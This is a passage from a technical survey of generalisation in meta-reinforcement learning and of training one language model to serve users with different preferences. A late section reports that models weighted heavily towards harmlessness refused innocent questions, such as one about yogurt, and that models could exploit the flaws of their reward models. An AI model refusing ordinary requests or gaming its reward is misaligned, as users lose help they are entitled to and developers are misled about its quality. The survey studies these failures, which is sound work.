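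The memorising network treats every new target as if it were the nearest training target. The second network blends two gaits and stumbles. All three networks fail at a target of 4, so only the targets between 1 and 3 distinguish them.

A simple test is to enter the nearest training target in place of the new one, such as 1 for a target of 1.4. The memorising network behaves exactly as before. The error of the network that interpolates badly falls from 1 to 0.4, while the third network's error rises from 0 to 0.4. A range problem shows up as small errors at new targets inside the range and errors that grow with distance beyond it.

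Memorising can also show up during training, when the return on new tasks starts to fall while the return on training tasks is still rising. In an extreme case, Ghosh and colleagues trained a maze policy on 50 levels, and it ended up worse on new levels than it had been at the start of training.

Each cause needs a different remedy. More training tasks from the same range help prevent memorising, and extra tasks near the change of gait help prevent poor interpolation. For a task outside the range, the policy needs a wider range of training tasks or more learning on the task itself.

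### A bound on the generalisation gap

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of a paper from October 2025, proves an upper limit on the gap for a meta-policy. The gap G is the average return after adaptation on n randomly drawn training tasks, minus the expected return after adaptation on the test tasks. If every reward lies between 0 and 1,

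$$G\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta;\tau_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(\phi_i;\tau_i\mid\theta)}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Parameters of the meta-policy |
| φᵢ | Parameters after adaptation to training task τᵢ |
| D | Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution, which is 0 if they are the same |
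| I | Mutual information: how much one quantity reveals about another |

The middle term reflects memorising, and it is large if the meta-policy's parameters contain a lot of information about which tasks happened to be in training. Quadrupling the number of training tasks halves this term if the amount of information stays the same.

D measures the shift between training and test tasks, and adding more tasks from the same training distribution does not reduce it. Suppose there are two kinds of task, split 50–50 in training and 60–40 in testing. D is then about 0.02, so the first term is about 20% of the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). The shift can actually change the average return by at most 10% of that maximum.

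Liu also divides the shift into differences in starting situations, dynamics and rewards, which could show an engineer what has changed. But the formula multiplies the largest difference over all situations and actions by the number of steps. If rewards are deterministic, even a tiny change in one reward makes the divergence infinite.

D is also infinite if training includes tasks that never occur in testing, although the extra variety may do no harm. Liu therefore derives a separate bound for policies trained on a broad set of tasks and tested on a narrower one. This bound is the sum of one term per training task, divided by the number of training tasks that match the target. If 10 of 100 training tasks match, adding 100 unrelated ones doubles the number of terms while the divisor stays at 10. The bound then gets worse unless the average term at least halves.

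The last of the three terms in the main bound does not disappear even with infinitely many training tasks. Liu concludes that some gap remains even without any shift, but an upper bound cannot establish this. If the meta-policy is fixed before any tasks are drawn, and training and test tasks come from the same distribution, the expected gap is exactly zero. If there are two equally likely tasks and adaptation always finds the right policy for each, the last term is still 1.18/(1 − γ). This is more than the largest possible return, so the bound is uninformative.

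The bound also doesn't measure how good the policy is, since a policy that is equally poor on training and test tasks has no generalisation gap. Liu relates the gap to lost return by comparing the meta-policy with the best shared meta-policy for the test tasks, assuming that training has found the highest possible training return. That shared meta-policy is the more lenient of the two standards described earlier. For learning from recorded data, Liu gives a version that compares each adapted policy with the task's own optimum and needs an extra term for training error.

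### Held-out tasks in Meta-World

Meta-World's ML10 benchmark has 10 kinds of robot-arm task for training and five others for testing, and ML45 has 45 for training and five for testing. The table shows average success rates on ML10. The MAML figures come from *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) and the rest from Soufi Enayati and colleagues. VariBAD, SDVT and CRAFT all infer a description of the task from recent experience and give it to the policy. CRAFT, Soufi Enayati and colleagues' own method, infers it without using the robot's actions.

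| Method | Training tasks | Test tasks | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 21.0% | 13.2% | 7.8 |
| VariBAD | 45% | 10% | 35 |
| SDVT | 66% | 23.7% | 42 |
| CRAFT | 69% | 19% | 50 |

MAML has by far the smallest generalisation gap, mainly because it also did badly on the training tasks. SDVT has the best test result, although its training result is slightly lower than CRAFT's. Soufi Enayati and colleagues attribute this to SDVT's "virtual training", in which the policy also practises on invented task descriptions. Results on individual test tasks varied widely between runs, so the difference between SDVT and CRAFT is weak evidence that SDVT does better on new tasks.

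The averages hide large differences between tasks. No method in the table succeeded more than 1.3% of the time at placing an object on a shelf or pulling a lever. The MAML study found the best transfer between mechanically similar tasks. For example, the robot learned to open a door with 80% success and then closed one with 42% success. But similarity did not always help, as the robot learned to close a drawer with 55% success but could open one only 4% of the time. CRAFT was better at opening drawers (43%) than closing doors (20%), the reverse of the MAML result. The MAML study also suggests that simple tasks such as reaching generalise better, although its policy succeeded at reaching only 3% of the time in training.

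In the same study, MAML generalised to the test tasks early on but later specialised on the training tasks, which is consistent with memorisation. It is harder to tell whether the test tasks lay outside the range of the training tasks, because there is no obvious scale for placing a task like opening a drawer between the training tasks or beyond them.

McLean and colleagues, who built Meta-World's successor, Meta-World+, found that MAML had about the same test success whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task. This agrees with Liu's point that extra tasks may bring little benefit if few of them resemble the target. McLean and colleagues also compared the two sets of rewards that Meta-World has used. RL², the recurrent network with a memory, did much worse with the older set, in which rewards can reach about 1,200 per step. Its network received these rewards as inputs without rescaling.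 Results from papers that used different sets of rewards are therefore not comparable.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figures, with more than 50% success on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45. Its policy has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, the memory is a small network that a gradient step updates at every time step. Between episodes, the policy keeps a summary of each one and retrieves the relevant summaries later. Without these summaries, test success on ML10 stayed at around 30%.

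METTA's result is hard to compare with the table because every method in its test could see the goal's coordinates, which Meta-World+ hides in its meta-learning tests. Each trial also lasted 25 episodes, compared with 10 episodes of adaptation in McLean and colleagues' tests. But the other methods that Najar and colleagues ran had the same advantages, and METTA beat them by up to about 40 percentage points. When the researchers replaced METTA's within-episode memory with two other common designs, the policy still learned the training tasks well but did much worse on the test tasks, so high training success is a poor guide to which design will generalise.

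Meta-World gives each task a single goal, while Teoh and colleagues' tests, described earlier, combined several goals with changes to the environment. Their generalists performed much worse than the specialists. This gap may reflect poor training as well as poor generalisation.

### Gradient updates or memory outside the range

In theory, a policy that adapts by gradient has an advantage on tasks outside the training range. Suppose a memory-based policy is trained on target speeds between 0 and 2 and then tested on a target of 3. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the tasks in the training distribution, so the policy's belief settles on a speed of 2 no matter how much evidence it receives, and the policy stays at that speed.

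Gradient updates depend directly on the rewards. If the loss is the squared distance from the target and the step size is 0.125, each update removes a quarter of the remaining distance. Starting at a speed of 1, the policy reaches 1.5, 1.88 and then 2.16, overtaking the memory-based policy at the third update. For a target of 1.5, the memory-based policy would probably be better, since it could find the right speed within one episode.

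Liu also argues that methods such as MAML keep the structure of an ordinary learning algorithm, so they can potentially adapt to any task eventually. On Meta-World with the current rewards, however, McLean and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in test success between MAML and RL². Ten episodes may be too few for MAML to benefit, and the test uses new kinds of task rather than familiar ones with more extreme settings. A better test would train both methods on speeds up to 2, test them at 3 and plot their returns over hundreds of episodes.

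*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) compares MAML with several memory and task-inference methods. The paper's own method, GLiBRL, turns each step of experience into learned features. It models the next state and reward as weighted sums of these features, with different weights for each task. It updates a probability distribution over the weights exactly, using Bayes' rule, and gives the policy the distribution's mean.

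GLiBRL had the highest overall test success on both ML10 and ML45. But when You and Kurniawati ranked the methods on each ML10 task, MAML had a slightly better average rank, 2.25 compared with 2.50. A method can have a better average rank but lower overall success if it wins narrowly on several tasks and loses heavily on a few.

GLiBRL's weights can take any value, so its belief can extend beyond the training tasks. The method may correctly infer that the target speed is 3, but its policy network has never received the corresponding weights as input and may respond badly to them.

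METTA seems to combine both approaches, because its memory learns by gradient steps during the test. These steps train the memory to predict one transformed version of its input from another. They do not directly raise the return, and the policy's parameters stay fixed. Najar and colleagues suggest that the updates help with unfamiliar kinds of task, but turning them off made little difference on ML10. Turning them off did greatly reduce success on new maze routes, and on a pushing task with a hidden goal, the policy without updates was still behind after 25 episodes. The updates therefore appear to help the policy find hidden information on familiar kinds of task, but they do not explain its success on new kinds.

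### Why some preferences get less training

A preference-conditioned policy can have similar gaps in its training even if the program draws preference vectors uniformly. Basaklar and colleagues point out that cautious preferences produce longer episodes. If a robot falls after 50 steps when it favours speed and lasts 500 steps when it saves energy, and both preferences get the same number of episodes, 91% of the data comes from the energy preference.

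Sampling weights uniformly also does not produce each behaviour equally often. In the earlier example with three gaits, the trot returned 7 on both goals and was the best gait for a quarter of all preferences. If it returned 6.1 on both, it would still be on the Pareto front, but it would be the best gait only when the weight on speed was between 0.4875 and 0.5125. Only 2.5% of uniform draws fall in that range, so the network would rarely be trained to trot.

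Lopsided preferences become rare as the number of goals grows. With k goals and preferences drawn uniformly, the probability that one goal has more than 90% of the weight is $k\times0.1^{k-1}$, which is 20% for two goals, 3% for three and 0.05% for five. A user who cares almost entirely about one of five goals would therefore depend on how well the network extrapolates from more balanced preferences.

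### Relabelling stored experience

PD-MORL's remedy is to reuse each recorded step for other preferences. In the version for problems with a fixed list of actions, training repeats these steps:

1. A worker draws a preference vector from its own part of the range and runs one episode. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated weighted return, and sometimes a random one.
2. It sends every step to the main program, including the separate reward for each goal.
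3. The main program draws several new preference vectors and stores a copy of the step with each.
4. It samples a batch of stored copies and calculates what the return estimate should be under each copy's preference.
5. It adjusts the shared network towards those values.

Relabelling is valid because the preference affects which action the robot chooses, but not what happens after that action. For example, a step that earns 2 for speed and −1 for energy is worth 1.7 to a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) and −0.7 to one with weights (0.1, 0.9). Relabelling requires an algorithm that can learn from actions another policy chose.

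Deep sea treasure is a game in which a submarine trades time against the value of the treasure it finds. Basaklar and colleagues report that early in training, most solutions fell in one part of the preference range because the submarine moved largely at random and ran out of time before reaching the deeper treasures. They credit relabelling with leading it to solutions in other parts of the range.

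Relabelling evens out the preferences in the data but not the situations. In the example of the falling robot, 91% of the steps would still show cautious movement, whatever preferences the copies are labelled with. The network would get plenty of examples with a preference for speed, but few would show a robot running fast. Parallel workers help if each contributes the same number of steps. Basaklar and colleagues warn that updates have to be conservative when the data can come from any preference, so the method may not find a dense front on very large problems.

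### Choosing where to train next

Another remedy is to focus training on the preferences where it is likely to help most. Xu and colleagues' PG-MORL does this for a population of separate policies. It trains the pairs of policy and preference vector that it predicts will enlarge the Pareto front most, basing its predictions on how each goal's return changed when similar policies were trained under various weights.

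The three original gaits have returns of (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10), which give a hypervolume of 61. If the program predicts that training the sprint for speed would give (11, 2) and training the trot with equal weights would give (8, 8), it trains the trot, because (8, 8) would raise the hypervolume to 72 and (11, 2) would raise it only to 63.

This differs from training on the preference with the lowest return. That return may be low because the task is hard, in which case more training would not raise it. An adversary that picks the worst-served preferences, as in some work on language models, can waste training on such cases unless it compares each return with the best achievable one.

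Selecting by predicted improvement has its own bias. In the example, hypervolume favours the middle of the front, so users who care mostly about speed would wait longer for a better sprint. Improvement is also harder to predict for a preference-conditioned policy, because training on one preference changes the shared parameters and may raise or lower returns on the others. A designer can reduce both problems by reserving some training for randomly drawn preferences and regularly retesting the policy across the whole range.

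## One language model for users with different preferences

A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Users disagree about what makes a good answer, as robot owners disagree about speed and energy, so a company that serves everyone with one model needs a universal policy.

### From human choices to several rewards

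Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers usually learn one from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns a score r(x, y) for each answer y to a prompt x, so that differences in score predict the choices:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

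This is the Bradley–Terry model. The program then trains the language model π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, KL measures how much the new model differs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

Developers can use a separate reward model for each goal, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each answer then gets one score per goal, and each user's preference vector defines a task, as it did for the robots. The goals can conflict sharply. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored answers from a model that had not yet been trained for either goal. The two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order only 26% of the time.

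### What one averaged reward does to a minority

Suppose 80% of users choose a detailed answer over a short one nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose the short one just as often. If developers pool the choices, the detailed answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. The table assumes that the starting model gives each answer half the time and that β is 0.5.

| | Majority | Minority |
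|---|---|---|
| Reward of detailed minus short, from the group's own choices | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Same difference, from pooled choices | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Users get their preferred answer from a model trained for their group | 99% | 99% |
| Users get their preferred answer from the shared model | 89% | 11% |

The pooled reward is too weak for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help.

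Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a general lower bound on a group's loss. The loss is the difference between the training objective's value for a model trained on the group's own reward and its value for the shared model. For a group that makes up a share η of the feedback, the bound has the form

$$\text{loss}\ \ge\ C\,\big[\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)\big]^2$$

With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. The bracket is the distance between each group's own probability and the pooled 74%, which is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority. The constant C depends on β and on the features the reward model uses. The published theorem omits the square, although its proof includes it. The proof also drops the term that makes a policy's probabilities add up to one. The bound's size is therefore unreliable,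 but the example confirms its direction.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It applies when the reward is the same for every user, so the shortfall it describes comes from missing information about each user's preference. A model that receives the user's preference can avoid this shortfall, even if all users share its parameters.

The researchers also tested pooled rewards on a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the users. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could follow, and the other wanted ones that only a PhD student in the field would understand. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

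| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once one group outnumbered the other, the reward model was less accurate than chance on the minority's preferences. At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the language model trained with this reward model beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's.

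Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts users into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains one language model, always improving it for the group currently worst off. This model's win rates were 57.5% and 60%. Each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. But at 10:1, the minority's win rate was below 50% for all three pairs of groups, and MaxMin-RLHF raised it above 55% for each pair.

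The resulting model still gets no information about which user it is answering. In the example with detailed and short answers, it could do no better than give each kind of answer half the time.

Separate reward models also work less well for small groups, because each model learns only from its own group's data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results approached the majority's. Their method instead learns a set of features from everyone's choices and gives each group its own weights on those features. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, not just the group's part of it. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, this makes the bound ten times smaller if everything else is equal. They report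 win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. Separate training is therefore a poor standard of comparison for a group with little data, since learning from other groups' data as well can improve its results.

### Ways to serve many preferences

Developers can give a model information about its user in several ways. Each avoids some of the causes of loss described in earlier sections, but not others.

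| Approach | What users share | What developers train | Losses it reduces | Losses that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | The starting model | One model per preference vector | Interference, missing information | Preferences without a model of their own |
| Weights in the prompt | All parameters | One model, on many preferences | Missing information | Interference, jumps, thin coverage |
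| Weights that alter parameters | Most parameters | Shared parameters and a part that varies with the weights | Missing information, some interference | Jumps, thin coverage |
| Mixing separate models | A few expert models | Usually one expert per goal | Interference in training | No training on the trade-offs in between |
| A user's choices in the prompt | All parameters | One model, on many users' choices | Some missing information | Wrong guesses about the user, interference |
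| A user's choices as training data | A starting point and features | The starting point, then a few weights per user | Some missing information, some interference | Wrong guesses, too few updates |

Writing the weights in the prompt requires no change to the network. Lee and colleagues use sentences such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." An older method, Rewards-in-Context, instead uses a target score for each goal, so a developer has to know the range of each reward and convert every preference into scores.

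Other methods use the preference to change the network itself. Panacea, for example, adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers and uses the preference weights to scale parts of them. This gives each goal some parameters of its own, so training for one goal should interfere less with the others. The model still has to be trained on enough different preferences.

Mixing methods avoid training on preferences almost entirely. Rewarded Soups trains one expert per goal from the same starting model, then averages the experts' parameters in the proportions the user asks for. Nothing in the training ensures that the averaged model performs well. Multi-Objective Decoding runs all the experts at once and mixes their predictions for the next token. It has a better theoretical basis, because the best model for a reward r under the penalty above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.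 If every expert $\pi_m$ is optimal for its own goal, the best model for weights w is therefore

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_m \pi_m(y\mid x)^{w_m}$$

This holds for whole answers, but the method applies the rule one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose two experts each begin half their answers with "Yes" and half with "It depends". They continue identically after "It depends", but after "Yes" one gives instructions and the other gives warnings. With equal weights, the exact rule almost always chooses an answer that begins with "It depends", because only those answers are likely under both experts. The token-by-token version still begins with "Yes" half the time, and then mixes two incompatible continuations.

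Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, report that mixing predictions in this way makes text markedly less fluent, and that averaging parameters can fail when goals compete. In their earlier work, combining the experts' internal states worked better than either method but not as well as models trained for particular preferences. They conclude that "meta-policy" methods, by which they mostly mean combining separately trained models, lose performance on specific preferences. Their conclusion therefore provides little evidence about a single model trained on many preferences.

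Another option is to leave the original model unchanged and correct its answers. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a separate model to rewrite an answer to better meet goals named in the prompt. The same corrector works with many language models, and the smallest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved the answers of a model with 70 billion. Because users describe goals in words, they can also name goals not used in training, and the corrector handled six of these. However, the prompt only lists the goals to improve, so a user cannot ask for a particular balance between them.

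### An adversary that chooses the preferences

A model that takes preference weights from its prompt must be trained on a range of weights, and the best range isn't obvious. Lee and colleagues first drew the training weights from fixed distributions. Concentrating on balanced weights worked best when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness. In the second case, the model hardly varied its answers with the weights.

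Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which for two goals has two parameters, α₁ and α₂. At (1, 1) every preference is equally likely, at (5, 5) most draws are near equal weights, and at (0.5, 0.5) most are lopsided. The training objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

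The program starts at (1, 1) and repeats four steps:

1. It draws eight prompts, each with a preference from the current distribution. The model answers them, and the reward models score the answers on every goal.
2. It converts each score into something close to a rank within the batch, so that a goal with large numbers does not dominate.
3. It estimates how the average weighted score would change with each parameter, $g_i$, then sets $\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}$. This makes low-scoring preferences more common.
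4. It draws 64 prompts with preferences from the new distribution and trains the model on the ordinary weighted reward using PPO.

Training to maximize the average return can leave a small group of preferences with low returns. If a change raises the return by 1 for 90% of preferences and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8. The adversary counteracts this by shifting training towards the preferences with the lowest returns.

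However, MAESTRO does not compare each return with the best achievable one. In the example with three gaits, even a perfect policy would have its lowest return at equal weights. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model, with much higher returns at the ends of the range than near the centre. Their adversary still did better than the three fixed distributions they tried, by a modest amount for harmlessness and helpfulness and by much more for humour and helpfulness.

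### One model against eleven

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, by adding small trainable matrices to it. They used two datasets of requests to an assistant, BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, and a third of Reddit posts to summarise. For two goals, they tested 11 preference vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The rewards came from small fixed networks, with versions of GPT-2 scoring helpfulness and harmlessness and a classifier scoring humour.

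The table gives averages over five runs. "Return" is the average weighted score at the preference the user asked for, and "worst" is the lowest of the 11. Bone Soups is a version of Rewarded Soups that trains its experts on mixtures of goals.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Return | Worst | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Return | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
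| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 4.55 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.08 |

In these BeaverTails results, MAESTRO had the best figure in every column and improved most on the worst-served preferences. Its higher return also shows that it gave good answers for the preference in the prompt, which hypervolume alone would not show. On summaries, it tied with Bone Soups on hypervolume (1.48 against 1.47) and came third on return.

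On the assistant tasks, MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded the front from 11 models, each trained separately for one preference vector. On BeaverTails, training those 11 models took 102 hours on one graphics processor, or about 9.3 hours each. Training MAESTRO for the whole range of preferences took 8.95 hours, about as long as training one of them. If sharing one model unavoidably made performance much worse, the separate models should have done better in this comparison.

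Lee and colleagues show the specialists' results only in plots, so the comparison can't rule out a gap of a few per cent. Longer training or a weaker penalty might also have improved the specialists.

An additional experiment suggests that the shared model could also be improved. An expert with one goal trains on that goal at full weight. A shared model that ignored its preference would see each of two goals at an average weight of one half, so the same KL penalty would count twice as much relative to the reward. When Lee and colleagues divided the penalty by the number of goals, the fronts improved. They took this to mean that the model had not fully learned to use the preference, although the smaller penalty also let the model move further from its starting point.

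The comparison with specialists covers only two goals at a time. With three goals, Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO only with the two soup methods and Rewards-in-Context, over 13 preference vectors, and MAESTRO covered the widest region of the four. These results are weak evidence about five or ten goals, where there are many more combinations to learn.

All the results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, with answers of at most 128 tokens. The robot experiments suggest that sharing one network across tasks causes fewer problems when the network is larger, so a larger language model might do at least as well. The starting model also matters. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, another method that writes weights in the prompt, its answers barely changed with the preference. Its developers had reported a wide front with a larger model and full retraining.

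The same small reward models supplied the rewards for training and the scores for testing, so a language model could score well by exploiting their mistakes. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored the answers, again without human judges, using reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The rescoring also revealed a fault in the harmlessness reward on HH-RLHF. Models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and these refusals scored well under the training reward but poorly under the new one.

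The test is informative only if the goals conflict, so that different preferences need different answers. For one pair of summary rewards, MAESTRO produced nearly the same summaries however the rewards were weighted, and even the specialists' summaries differed only slightly. The assistant goals of helpfulness and harmlessness are a better test because they can conflict. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness. It added advice about licences if the weights were equal, and refused if all the weight was on harmlessness.

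The model's ability to adjust to preferences also carried over to other goals. After training on one pair of assistant goals, the model received a prompt with weights for the other pair. Its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's range with the same prompt.

### Learning the weights during training

MEAL, a method that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Meta-Aligner*, also changes the preferences used in training, but it chooses them separately for each prompt. A small network, $f_\psi$, reads the prompt and outputs a preference vector, w. Another small network, g, turns w into a list of numbers, which MEAL adds to the language model's last internal state:

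$$h=h_{\text{base}}+g(w)$$

The output layer then converts h into a score for every next token. Because that layer is linear, the preference raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt and the position in the answer. For instance, it can make "sorry" more likely everywhere, and the model then continues from the words it has already written. A preference in the prompt can affect the answer in more ways because every layer can use it.

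In each round of training, the language model first writes answers using the weights that $f_\psi$ proposes, and the program keeps the best-scoring 70%. The inner loop then updates the trainable parameters on the language model's side to make these answers more likely, while $f_\psi$ stays fixed. Finally, the outer loop adjusts $f_\psi$ so that its weights also make the answers more likely. A second term in the objective keeps the weights close to ones calculated from the reward scores. During this phase, most of the language model stays frozen.

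This is meta-learning in a looser sense than MAML, because the outer loop does not optimize parameters to adapt well to a new user. After training, the user enters a preference vector in place of the network's output, with no further adaptation.

The researchers used language models with 0.6 billion parameters for summaries and 4 billion for an assistant. In their plots, MEAL had the outermost front for harmlessness versus helpfulness and for helpfulness versus humour, and roughly equalled Rewarded Soups on one pair of summary goals. They included only some results from separately trained models because of the cost, so the study is weak evidence about the optimality gap.

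The most useful result comes from replacing the learned weights. Random weights did worse, and weights calculated directly from the reward scores did worse still. The units of the rewards may be part of the reason. The calculation takes a softmax of the scores divided by 0.5, so an answer that scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If 2 is a poor score for helpfulness and 1 is a good one for harmlessness, those weights wrongly present the answer as more helpful than harmless.

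### Learning from a few of the user's choices

Most people would struggle to say whether they want 60% or 80% helpfulness, but they can more easily choose between two answers. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a few of a user's choices in the prompt and trains the model to predict which of two new answers that user would prefer. It treats each user as a task. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to each user through its input, like the memory-based policies described earlier.

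A user's N choices between two answers can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, or 256 for eight choices. The model can optionally write a description of the user first and then use it when answering. Singh and colleagues report that, with this step, the model performs as well as one that receives the true description.

Real data of this kind is scarce, so the researchers generated more than a million choices by synthetic users. They found that the data had to be varied and that each user had to be consistent. The personalised answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time for synthetic users and 70% of the time for real people, on open-ended questions. The first figure comes from an automatic judge, so the two are not directly comparable. Both show that a user's past choices help, but neither measures how the personalised model compares with one trained for that user alone.

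Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use MAML instead. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared scoring functions:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The inner loop starts from a shared set of weights and adapts them to user i with a few gradient steps on that user's choices. The outer loop tests the adapted weights on other choices by the same user, then improves both the starting weights and the scoring functions. It also counts users with high errors more heavily, so that unusual users have more influence on the starting weights.

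One argument is that training each user's parameters from scratch fails because the parameters easily overfit to a few choices. Suppose answers are scored for detail and warmth, and a user who values both equally has made one choice, preferring an answer that was one point more detailed and equally warm. Starting from weights of (0, 0), one training step of size 1 gives (0.5, 0), which gives warmth no weight. If most users like both and training starts from shared weights of (1, 1), the same step gives (1.27, 1). A user who dislikes warmth would need more choices and more steps, so the shared start helps typical users most.

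Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently beat the alternatives in their tests. It produces a reward model, so a developer still has to use its scores to select answers or train a language model. A model trained on three or four of a user's choices is also a weak specialist. To measure the optimality gap, researchers would need thousands of choices from each user and a separate model for each user.

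Personalisation can still fail minority users when evidence is scarce. Suppose 80% of users are of one type and 20% of another, and each choice points to the user's true type 75% of the time. If two of a user's first three choices point to the minority type and one to the majority type, the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of the majority. A system that guesses the more likely type will treat someone as a minority user only if all three choices point that way. It will misjudge 58% of minority users and fewer than 2% of majority users. With nine choices, it will still misjudge about 17% of minority users.

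### Two ways to fail a user

A user can get a poor answer because the model used the wrong preference or because it could not carry out the right one. Let w be the user's true weights, ŵ the weights the system used, and $\pi^*_w$ the best policy for w. The user's total loss is

$$J_w(\pi^*_w)-J_w(\pi_{\hat w})=\underbrace{J_w(\pi^*_w)-J_w(\pi^*_{\hat w})}_{\text{wrong preference}}+\underbrace{J_w(\pi^*_{\hat w})-J_w(\pi_{\hat w})}_{\text{poor execution}}$$

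The robot owner with weights of (0.9, 0.1) for speed and energy loses 2.2 if the system assumes equal weights, because even a perfect policy then trots and earns 7 instead of 9.2. If the trot is also poor and returns only 6 on each goal, the owner loses another 1. Better training could remove the second loss, but only better information about the owner would remove the first. The second loss can even be negative if the model's mistake happens to suit the owner.

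Lee and colleagues test how well a model follows preferences it is given, because they enter the preference weights directly and score the answers with those same weights. In Singh and colleagues' human study, people who preferred the unpersonalised answer may have done so because the model inferred their tastes wrongly, or because it inferred them correctly but answered poorly.

The weights a user enters can also be wrong. A user who asks for 80% harmlessness probably doesn't want the model to refuse questions about yogurt. A model that refuses them has carried out the request well according to the training reward, but that reward doesn't measure what the user meant by harmlessness.

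A developer can tell the two failures apart by showing a dissatisfied user answers from the same model at several other preference settings. If the user prefers one of these answers, the original setting was probably wrong. If none is satisfactory but a model trained on that user's choices gives a good answer, the shared model caused the failure.
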